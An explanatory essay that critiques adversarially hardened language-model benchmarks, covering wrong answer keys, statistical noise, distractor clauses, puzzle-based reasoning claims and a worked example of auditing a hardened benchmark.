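Filtering for questions that models fail tends to accumulate wrong answer keys, which make the whole benchmark worse at separating stronger from weaker models. If a share w of the keys is wrong and no model matches a wrong key by accident, a model with true accuracy p scores (1 − w)p. With 30% wrong keys, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become scores of 63% and 56%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

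Scores nearer 50% also have larger standard errors, so the models are harder to separate than the smaller gap alone suggests. On 1,000 items, treating the two scores as independent, the gap falls from 6.3 standard errors to 3.2. The benchmark would need about four times as many items to separate the models as well as before. If weaker models match wrong keys more often, the gap shrinks further. For example, if the strong model matches 10% of them and the weak one 20%, the scores become 66% and 62%.

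This gives a rough test for a hardened benchmark. If wrong answer keys alone caused the drop, every model's score and the gaps between models should shrink by about the same proportion. If the gaps shrink proportionally less than the scores, that suggests some of the new difficulty is real.

### What ATAD's scores show

Yoa and colleagues tested 12 models on four 700-item ATAD benchmarks, each written by a different model, and compared scores on the first, easy versions with scores on the final versions. They report an average drop of 37.3 percentage points, but the average calculated from the 48 pairs of scores in their table is 28.0 points. Their figure matches the average relative drop, in percent.

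Two of the models scored suspiciously low even on the easy items. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 37–46% right and Gemini 1.5 Flash 40–51%, while the older Claude 3 Haiku got 79–92%. On the final GPT-4o items, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 2% on a task with five options, where guessing would score 20%. A scoring problem is a likely cause. For instance, ATAD's stored answers number sentences from 0 while its prompts number them from 1, and a model that used the wrong numbering would fail nearly everything. Without these two models, the average drop is 29.7 points.

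The most interesting scores are on the items that GPT-4o generated, because Yoa and colleagues use them to simulate the arrival of future models.

| Model | Easy versions (%) | Final versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.29 | 72.43 |
| o4-mini | 91.86 | 72.43 |
| o3-mini | 93.71 | 72.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.00 | 68.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.00 | 67.71 |

The two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, serve as the future models. Yoa and colleagues conclude that the benchmark still distinguishes between models, because these two no longer score near the ceiling and do not score higher than GPT-4o. They write that both score lower than GPT-4o, but o4-mini ties with it and o3-mini is behind by two items out of 700.

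The standard error of each final score is about 1.7 points, which is too large to rank the top three models in the table. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo grew from 3.3 points on the easy benchmark to 4.7 on the harder one, but the standard errors grew too, so the lead fell from 2.4 standard errors to 1.9. On these figures, the harder benchmark is no better than the easy one at separating GPT-4o from a much older model. An item-by-item comparison would be more precise, since all the models answered the same questions.

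The same scores therefore allow a less favorable reading. If o4-mini is better at this kind of reasoning than GPT-4o, a benchmark on which they tie doesn't measure the difference, and faulty items may be lowering both scores. But o4-mini may not be better at noticing a sentence that doesn't fit, since it is a small model and scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on the easy versions.

The test is clearer with two models that start far apart. GPT-4o led the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 24 to 27 points on the easy versions of all four benchmarks. If wrong answer keys were the only cause of the drop in scores, this gap would shrink in the same proportion as GPT-4o's score. The "proportional" column shows the gap that would then remain.

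| Benchmark written by | Gap, easy versions (points) | Gap, final versions (points) | Proportional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0 | 25.4 | 20.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.7 | 29.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.7 | 16.1 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | −2.7 | 12.4 |

The final gaps between the two models have standard errors of about 2.6 points. Claude's benchmark separates the models better than its easy versions did, which is good evidence that at least some of its added difficulty is real. The results for GPT-4o's and Gemini's benchmarks point the same way but are less certain. Llama 3.3 70B's benchmark no longer shows a gap. On its items about tone, the small model scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 48%. Wrong answer keys could produce this reversal if GPT-4o gave the true answer more often, so someone should read those items before using them.

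One of ATAD's seven tasks also looks doubtful regardless of the ranking. It asks whether it is true or false that a paragraph's sentences are in a coherent order, so guessing would score about 50%. On GPT-4o's final items, 11 of the 12 models scored between 14% and 30%. On Gemini's items, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 1 in 100 right. Guessing can't explain scores that low. Most likely, the loop kept reordered paragraphs that the student had accepted as coherent, and the other models accepted them too. The models may be missing a real break in the order. But some paragraphs read equally well in more than one order, and in those cases the answer key is wrong. Asking people to judge the paragraphs without seeing the answer key would show which explanation is right.

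Yoa and colleagues also followed single items through four versions, labelled easy, hard, extreme and impossible. In the loop run entirely by GPT-4o, average accuracy across the tested models was 83.9, 83.3, 80.7 and 70.9%. The researchers take the steady decline as confirmation that each version is harder than the last. However, they included only items that reached the fourth version, and according to the protocol, the student had to solve the first three versions but not the fourth. This selection could produce part of the sudden drop at the end even if all four versions were equally hard, at least for GPT-4o and for models that tend to give the same answers. In a loop with models from three companies, the last step lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

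### Rankings that depend on the adversary

If hardening removes shortcuts, models that relied on them should fall in the ranking, so a changed ranking is not always a bad sign. In that case, different adversaries should produce roughly the same new ranking, because the filtered benchmarks would all measure the same ability with less influence from shortcuts.

Phang and colleagues tested this with 18 adversary models on MultiNLI, SNLI and the multiple-choice common-sense tests Cosmos QA and Social IQa. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from the training data, then removed the test items those classifiers often got right. They trained each of the 18 models separately, scored it on the test sets filtered by each adversary, and averaged the scores over repeated training and filtering runs.

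Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets, but the ranking of models changed with the adversary. On the full MultiNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of the language model DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and chance is about 33%. Many models' scores were so close that a few items were enough to reorder them. On the two commonsense tests, scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied with the adversary.

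Models also did especially badly on tests they had filtered themselves. Almost all fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool a model, shows a similar effect. In its second and third rounds, most of the tested models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-large, the model people were trying to fool in those rounds, scored clearly below it. ATAD's tables show no such pattern. GPT-4o lost 22 points on the benchmark it had written and solved itself, about the same as the other models.

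The remaining items also tended to be ones that people disagreed about. Five annotators had labelled each item in the MultiNLI and SNLI tests, and the majority label became the key. The stronger the adversary, the less the annotators agreed on the items that survived. The items the filter removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model was the adversary. Phang and colleagues note that low agreement could mean that an item is hard enough for careless people to get wrong, is ambiguous, or has an incorrect label. In each case, scoring models against a single key makes their comparison depend on the most disputed items.

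They suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. Filtering with several adversaries at once might make the rankings more stable, but it wouldn't solve the problem of disputed items, because every adversary tended to select them. Nearly all the models were BERT-style systems fine-tuned for each task, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current language models.

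### Using people as the standard

A ranking of models cannot show whether an item that every model fails is hard or broken. If skilled people reliably get the item right, though, the answer key is probably correct and the difficulty is probably real. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned this idea into a measure called AdvScore.

They fit the two-parameter model to the answers of people and language models together. For each item, they calculate the margin μ, which is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means of above-average ability within the group. The score is

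AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where δ measures disagreement among the most expert people and κ is a bonus for discrimination. The score for a benchmark is the average over its items.

Sung and colleagues compared four sets of questions. They made one, AdvQA, by having skilled trivia writers compose questions while watching how several models responded. Editors and teams of trivia experts then removed faulty questions, which left 182. Of the other three sets, TrickMe also has trivia written to fool a model, FM2 has claims to check against evidence, and Bamboogle has general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer.

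| | AdvScore | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Discrimination bonus κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Bamboogle shows why the margin matters, because its questions discriminate as well as AdvQA's but are easier for the models than for people. Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024. Bamboogle and FM2 scored below zero from 2022 onward, and TrickMe, which had the highest score in 2020, fell sharply. AdvQA's score declined least. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so AdvQA's positive score may not hold for current ones.

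Sung and colleagues define κ as 1 − e^(−T), where T is the item's information added up over all abilities. For the two-parameter model, that total equals the item's discrimination, a, so κ oddly doesn't depend on the item's difficulty. The penalty for ambiguity is less convincing. It measures how much the fitted probability of a correct answer varies among experts, so it is largest for items that separate the experts well. An ambiguous item should have a flat curve, which gives every expert the same probability and makes the penalty zero. This does little damage in practice, because a flat curve also makes the margin zero, and that protects the score from broken items.

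AdvScore measures how much better people do than models, which is narrower than difficulty. A sound question that neither can answer will score about zero, so the measure suits tasks that people do well, such as everyday reasoning, better than research-level problems. It also needs many human answers: Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 for AdvQA.

### Controlling for difficulty

A hardened benchmark contains a larger share of hard items than the original, so a model's score on it says little about how often the model would fail in ordinary use. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, show how to recover the original score. They estimate each item's difficulty from the average error of a group of earlier models, sort the items into bands of similar difficulty, and calculate the new model's accuracy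 in each band. The overall score is then

score = Σₕ p(h) × R(h)

where p(h) is the share of items in band h and R(h) is the model's accuracy there. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy items and 45% of hard ones right. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 70%. If only 20% of the original items were hard, its original score would be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 85%.

The method was tested on three standard sets of small images. Each adversarial set combined a random sample of the original images with the hardest images from the remainder. After networks were trained on these sets, the adversarial test images were used to estimate each network's accuracy on the original mixture, and the estimate was compared with its measured accuracy.

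| Images and network | Adversarial test (%) | Estimate for original mixture (%) | Measured on original mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.05 | 76.42 | 76.69 |
| MNIST, simple network | 70.94 | 83.56 | 84.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network, balanced classes | 65.41 | 78.75 | 74.97 |

The first two estimates are within a point of the measured accuracy. The third is almost four points too high, because the hard images in that set were split evenly across classes, unlike the original hard images. The method works only if the items in each band are typical of original items of the same difficulty.

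Many hardened benchmarks don't meet this condition. A filter based on one adversary keeps the items in each band that the adversary happens to do poorly on, and adaptive generation adds items that weren't in the original set. If a filter removes every item in a band, that band can't be reweighted. Reweighting also doesn't remove items with wrong answer keys, which mostly end up in the hardest band and are counted there in their original proportion.

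Accuracy within each difficulty band is still worth reporting. If a model does equally well on original and hardened items of the same difficulty, its overall score is lower because the hardened set has a larger share of difficult items. If it does worse on the hardened items within a band, the hardening has changed something besides difficulty, and finding out what requires a closer look at the items.

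### Noise between training runs

Collecting fresh responses from a finished model shows how repeatable its score is. A developer testing a new training method also faces randomness from training, because training the same model twice with different random seeds produces somewhat different models.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, measured how much performance on several popular benchmarks varies between training runs. They compared eight runs of a 410-million-parameter language model, which differed only in their random seeds, at ten points during training. An item counted as noisy if the probability of a correct answer varied a lot from run to run. After they controlled for difficulty, HellaSwag had about three times as much noise as MMLU.

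Their proposed explanation is that HellaSwag's makers chose wrong endings that looked plausible to a weaker model. The right ending is then only slightly more probable than its closest rival, and a small change in the model can reverse the order. If that is correct, the filtering that made HellaSwag hard also made it less reliable for comparing small models. But a model of this size lacks most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so its steadier results there may just reflect consistent guessing.

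Haupt and colleagues point out that the noise could be smaller or larger in leading models, since no public set of repeated training runs exists at that scale. Their figures also describe single items. If the random changes are independent, they will mostly cancel over thousands of items, but if a seed makes many items easier or harder together, the overall score will vary too. Developers can check this by training a small model several times and comparing the overall scores before crediting a gain of a point or two to a new method.

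## What a lower score does and does not show about reasoning

Suppose fresh responses confirm that models really do score lower on a hardened benchmark. Researchers often draw a larger conclusion from such a fall, namely that the models' earlier high scores did not come from reasoning. That argument needs four premises:

1. The answer keys are right, and every item has an answer that a solver could reach.
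2. The changed items test the same ability as the originals.
3. The change would not trouble a solver who has that ability.
4. No other demand explains the fall, such as reading a longer text, keeping to a format, seeing small details or writing out hundreds of steps.

Even if all of these premises hold, the conclusion is a matter of degree. A model that falls from 95% to 63% still solves most of the changed items, and guessing can't explain this success when the answers are numbers. The best-known disputes about the premises concern two papers by Apple researchers.

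### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers, leaving the solution steps unchanged. Other versions added clauses that require more work, or a clause that has no bearing on the answer. The table shows four of the 25 models tested.

| Accuracy (%) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
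|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. But it isn't clear that most models did worse when the names and numbers in the questions changed. The study's significance test treated each model's original score as exact, although it came from only 100 questions, and a score of 88% on that many questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), argued for a test that allows for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the falls are not significant under that test, though they doubt that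 such testing adds much to their main point.

Nearly all the models did fall, which looks like strong evidence. But every model was compared with the same 100 questions, so if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, all the scores would fall together. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in the new versions are indeed larger on the whole. They retested 20 of the models and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

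log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + β₂ × γ + u

P is the probability of a correct answer, "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, so a question with 12 and 300 gets 1.08 + 2.48 = 3.56. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions when the γ term was left out, and four of those eight still did when it was included.

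The remaining drops in score had different causes. The small model phi-2 did no worse on the new versions when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic, but for phi-2 the new versions tested both. The scores of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B fell only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers made little or no difference. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for these two drops was patterns learned in training, which Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected in all the models.

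Scores may have fallen even where the result was not statistically significant, because 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop. The retest also left out OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point in the original figures.

The versions with extra clauses require more work. In one, the per-minute price of a phone call drops after 10 minutes and again after 25, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, which they take as a sign that the models were matching patterns. However, they acknowledge that one clause may add more than one step. The discount, for example, requires a comparison as well as a multiplication. Accuracy also didn't fall this way in every model they tested, since o1-preview did about as well with two more clauses (94.0%) as with one clause fewer (93.6%).

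### Clauses that should not matter

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most and provided the strongest case against the models' reasoning. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Whether such a mistake counts against a model depends on the wording of the question. Another question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview calculated last year's price, which is simply wrong. A third asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer key ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably assume the questioner mentioned it for a reason.

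*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation. Apple had not released its items, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, which yielded 945 usable questions. On these, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

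Some of the rejected clauses were not just ambiguous but changed the correct answer. One reported that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". That changes the score, so a model could match the old answer key only by wrongly ignoring the clause. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so for that model the difference can't be due to newer models being better.

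The first auditor removed 88% of the clauses and may have removed the most tempting ones along with the unfair ones, which would make the remaining items too easy. This is less likely because a second auditor, Claude Opus, removed only 64% and the drop in score was still indistinguishable from zero. With 117 questions, the experiment would detect a drop of thirty points but could miss a drop of a few points.

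Misjudging what the questioner wants can't fully explain the smaller models' results in the original study. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A solver whose only mistake was assuming that the clause mattered should have learned from eight examples to ignore it. Giving the same items to people would help settle how many are fair, because it would show whether the irrelevant clauses trouble competent solvers.

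### Is resisting distraction part of reasoning?

An unrelated document is a fairer distraction than a plausible clause, because no sensible reading makes it relevant. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested both unrelated and tailored distractions on eleven existing benchmarks. They added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", a distracting text that a language model wrote for that question. Here are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

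| Accuracy (%) | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| MultiHop-RAG (questions about supplied documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| TauBench retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 25.2 |

The 12-point loss on GPQA with a random document is about three standard errors, and a misunderstanding of the question can't easily explain it. The AIME loss could be chance, since that test has only 30 problems. On MultiHop-RAG, the random document lowered the score only a little, while the hard negative lowered it a great deal. But a model answering questions about documents is supposed to rely on them, so a plausible but misleading text changes the evidence as well as adding noise. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped with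 the answer, which reduced the data by 2.7%. Distractors that make a different answer reasonable need a separate check.

The abstract reports a fall of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. The 80% fall was for a model with 8 billion parameters, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest fall was 38%. Both are relative falls in a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. With an arithmetic mean, the falls are 45% and 29% respectively.

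Picking out the relevant information is surely part of solving a word problem. A pupil who subtracts every number in the problem has not understood the question, even if the subtraction is right. Picking out relevant information is less obviously part of drawing a conclusion from a fixed list of premises. An AI agent that searches files and reads web pages does need to resist distraction. Lee and colleagues found that tools which improved results on clean inputs worsened results on noisy ones. A benchmark can therefore reasonably count resistance to distraction or leave it out, as long as its makers say which. Reporting clean and noisy scores separately avoids mistaking an easily distracted model for one that can't solve the underlying problem.

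### Puzzles that nobody could solve

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on puzzles that grew larger while the rules stayed the same. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack general reasoning ability beyond certain levels of complexity.

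In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that these puzzles have no solution. The program that checked the answers could only test whether a list of moves was valid, so it scored every response to these impossible puzzles as a failure. An exhaustive search of the possible moves would have revealed the fault before any model was tested.

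Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version and replied that models mostly start failing earlier, at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. But the point at which failures start seems to depend on the model. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can carry at most three pairs across. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

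The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. If the boat holds four people, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without ever separating an actor from the right agent. Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs takes almost 200 moves but hardly any search.

### Did the models run out of room?

The Tower of Hanoi dispute is about whether a demand other than reasoning explains the lower scores. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

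Lawsen argued that the models were running into limits on output length. By Lawsen's corrected arithmetic, each move takes about 10 tokens (pieces of text), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, which take about 41,000, but not for 13. Yet most models collapsed before nine disks, and the final list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. The output limit therefore does not explain the early collapse.

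Lawsen then suggested that the models chose to stop, and quoted one response that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but with eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found the first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves needed, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to save space. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, giving the current position with each request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks. They ran ten trials for each size, enough to show that asking for shorter answers didn't solve the problem.

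Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small, informal test. This tests a different ability, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model can write from memory without being able to carry out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, and performance did not improve. Both results are consistent with the models knowing the method but being unable to follow it accurately for hundreds of moves.

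A third puzzle, Blocks World, has a fault that worked against the models. The prompt specifies the smallest number of moves, but the scoring accepts any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is generally much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have done extra work that could not raise its score.

### Sharp falls from small errors

A constant rate of small errors can produce a sudden collapse in scores that looks as if the model had switched to a worse method. This can happen when the model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability and one wrong move ruins the solution.

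| Disks | Moves needed | Solved at 99% accuracy per move (%) | Solved at 99.9% accuracy per move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01 | 36 |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01 | 2 |

At 99% accuracy per move, the model seems to collapse between five and eight disks, although its chance of a mistake on each move stays the same.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied such failures with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks. They found that independent errors don't fit the data well. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier text build up with the length of the task, and the output is wrong once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of plausible ways to go wrong. For q = 2, it reduces to

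accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The formula fitted many of the results closely, though it deviated on some tasks and failed completely on one. A good fit does not prove that the mechanism is right, but it does show that a steep fall is compatible with one method becoming less reliable as the task gets longer.

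Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and the collapse remained. But the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe come from the model's internal calculations, so they would also occur at temperature zero.

The collapse also appears in models released after early 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain puzzle size. They assume that accuracy would decline gradually with real algorithmic reasoning and collapse abruptly with pattern matching. But for the Tower of Hanoi, they also give the formula behind the table above and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which explanation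 is right.

A person writing out 1,023 moves without a physical puzzle to look at would also make mistakes. If the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can carry out long procedures without error, the model's mistakes are real failures, and they matter to anyone who wants it to do such work unaided. They are weaker evidence about whether the model can work out what to do.

### What a set of failures measures

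When test items are chosen because a model fails them, that model's score is even weaker evidence of its general ability. Bowman and Dahl argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that building a test to make current models fail guarantees low scores, obscures the abilities the test was meant to measure, and removes skills the adversary model has already mastered. For example, if one model fails 3% of ordinary items and another fails 40%, each will score zero on a set made up of its own failures.

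On this view, adversarial items show where the adversary is weak. This can be useful because ordinary samples miss rare failures. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one ordinary item in 2,000, a random test of 1,000 items has a 61% chance of including no examples of it. A person who suspects the mistake and can try many wordings, as on Dynabench, may find it in an afternoon. One sound example is enough to refute the claim that the model never makes that mistake.

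A failure found by adversarial search is not enough to show how often the mistake happens, or that the model's other answers came from a shortcut. The most useful report of such a search would describe the failure and what triggers it, then use a random sample to estimate how often the trigger occurs in practice. An average score over the failures the search happened to find provides neither the description nor the estimate.

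### Hard for people and hard for models

Testing people on an item can show whether it is sound and whether a competent solver finds it easy. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on LogiEval, a set of 6,235 questions from law school, business school, civil service and other exams. Seven reasoning models each scored about 80%. The paper reports that models solve some problems that most people get wrong and fail others of moderate difficulty, and concludes that models reason differently from people.

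| Share of people who answered correctly (%) | Share of model answers that were correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 18 | 85.7 |
| 31 | 0 |
| 41 | 100 |
| 63 | 0 |
| 85 | 100 |

Each row rests on only seven model answers, and there were seven models, so each row is probably a single question. Five questions are far too few to support a claim about how models reason, but each one is still worth reading closely. If 63% of people match the answer key and no model does, the key is probably right, and the question may reveal a real weakness in the models.

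LogiEval-Hard is a subset of 1,617 questions that a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got wrong in most of three attempts. A larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 38% on it. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of basic limits on reasoning that persist in larger models. They write that Gemini also failed 82.3% of the questions the small model failed, but a score of 38% means it failed 62%. Guessing would score about 30%, given the number of options per question. On the largest group of questions, which ask what follows from a text, Gemini scored 28%. Most questions in LogiEval-Hard have three options, so this is probably below chance, which suggests either that the models share a mistake or that a group of answer keys is wrong. Human accuracy on these questions would help show which explanation is right, and the exams recorded it for many of their questions.

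*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had failed. The top five of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98% when they answered each question once. Their average was 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, including on slightly different versions.

As with LogiHard's all-or-nothing scoring, the stricter rule alone could produce this drop. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer correctly five times in a row on 86% of questions. The lower figure is still more useful to someone who needs a model to be right every time, but it doesn't show a separate failure of reasoning. Most of the wrong answers don't show one either, since 73% of them came from misperceiving an image. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less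 with these errors than with text, as one would expect if the problem was perception.

### How long the difficulty lasts

Claims about the limits of AI models also age quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a set of interactive environments in which a player has to work out the rules by acting. At the time, people could solve every environment, and leading models scored below 1%. A gap that large on a sound test looks like the best possible evidence that models lack an ability.

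Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The March scores may well have measured the March models accurately, but they did not predict what the next models could learn. Nor does the later success show that the earlier models already had the ability.

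GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model and environments were the same, so the model was capable of earning the 30 points it lost with the standard setup. Someone who saw only the standard score could easily have attributed those failures to a limit on the model's reasoning.

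## Carrying out a full check of a hardened benchmark

An invented example shows how the checks fit together. A benchmark maker has 400 four-option questions about short company reports, and the target ability is working out answers from a report. A language model, which will serve as the adversary, scores 90% on them. The maker then hardens the questions with a search like HARDEN's, in which a rewriting model may change anything but the correct answer. The maker keeps the lowest-scoring versions, and the adversary scores 60% on them.

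Three more measurements divide up the 30-point fall.

| What the adversary answers | Accuracy (%) | Part of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 90 | |
| Neutral rewrites of the originals | 86 | 4 points from rewriting |
| Hardened items, with the responses used to select them | 60 | |
| Hardened items, with fresh responses | 66 | 6 points from chance selection |
| The same, without items that have wrong or ambiguous keys | 74 | 8 points from keys |

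Rewriting explains the drop from 90% to 86%, and chance selection and bad keys explain the drop from 74% to 60%. The 12 points between 86% and 74% still need an explanation.

### Rewriting without asking for difficulty

To make a neutral rewrite, the benchmark's maker uses the same model that wrote the hardened version but asks it only for new wording. The rewrite changes the same parts of the item as the hardened version and goes through the same checks. The maker keeps one rewrite of each item without looking at any scores. If accuracy falls on the neutral rewrites, the cause is the rewriting and not the search for difficulty.

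The effect of rewriting questions on scores varies too much to assume. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, report that paraphrasing HellaSwag lowered the scores of models with no known exposure to it by about 21 points. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models scored 7 points lower on average when 100 MMLU questions referred to their subject indirectly, and almost 20 points lower in law and ethics. But in *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested five models on careful rewrites of 200 GSM8K and 200 ARC questions and found changes ranging from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.5.

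*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a similar control when rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary use. Targeted rewriting raised the share of prompts that a classifier accepted as ordinary from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes to the sentences raised it only to 15.1%. Such a control is convincing only if it changes the text about as much as the targeted rewriting does.

The instructions to the model can be short. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked a model to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, and kept the answer options in their original order. Opoku and Banahene also ran a script to confirm that every number and the correct answer had been preserved. For *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), the researchers read the 60 items per benchmark whose scores had changed most, then had two models check whether each rewritten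 text still supported the answer. They widened their error bars to account for cases where the two models disagreed.

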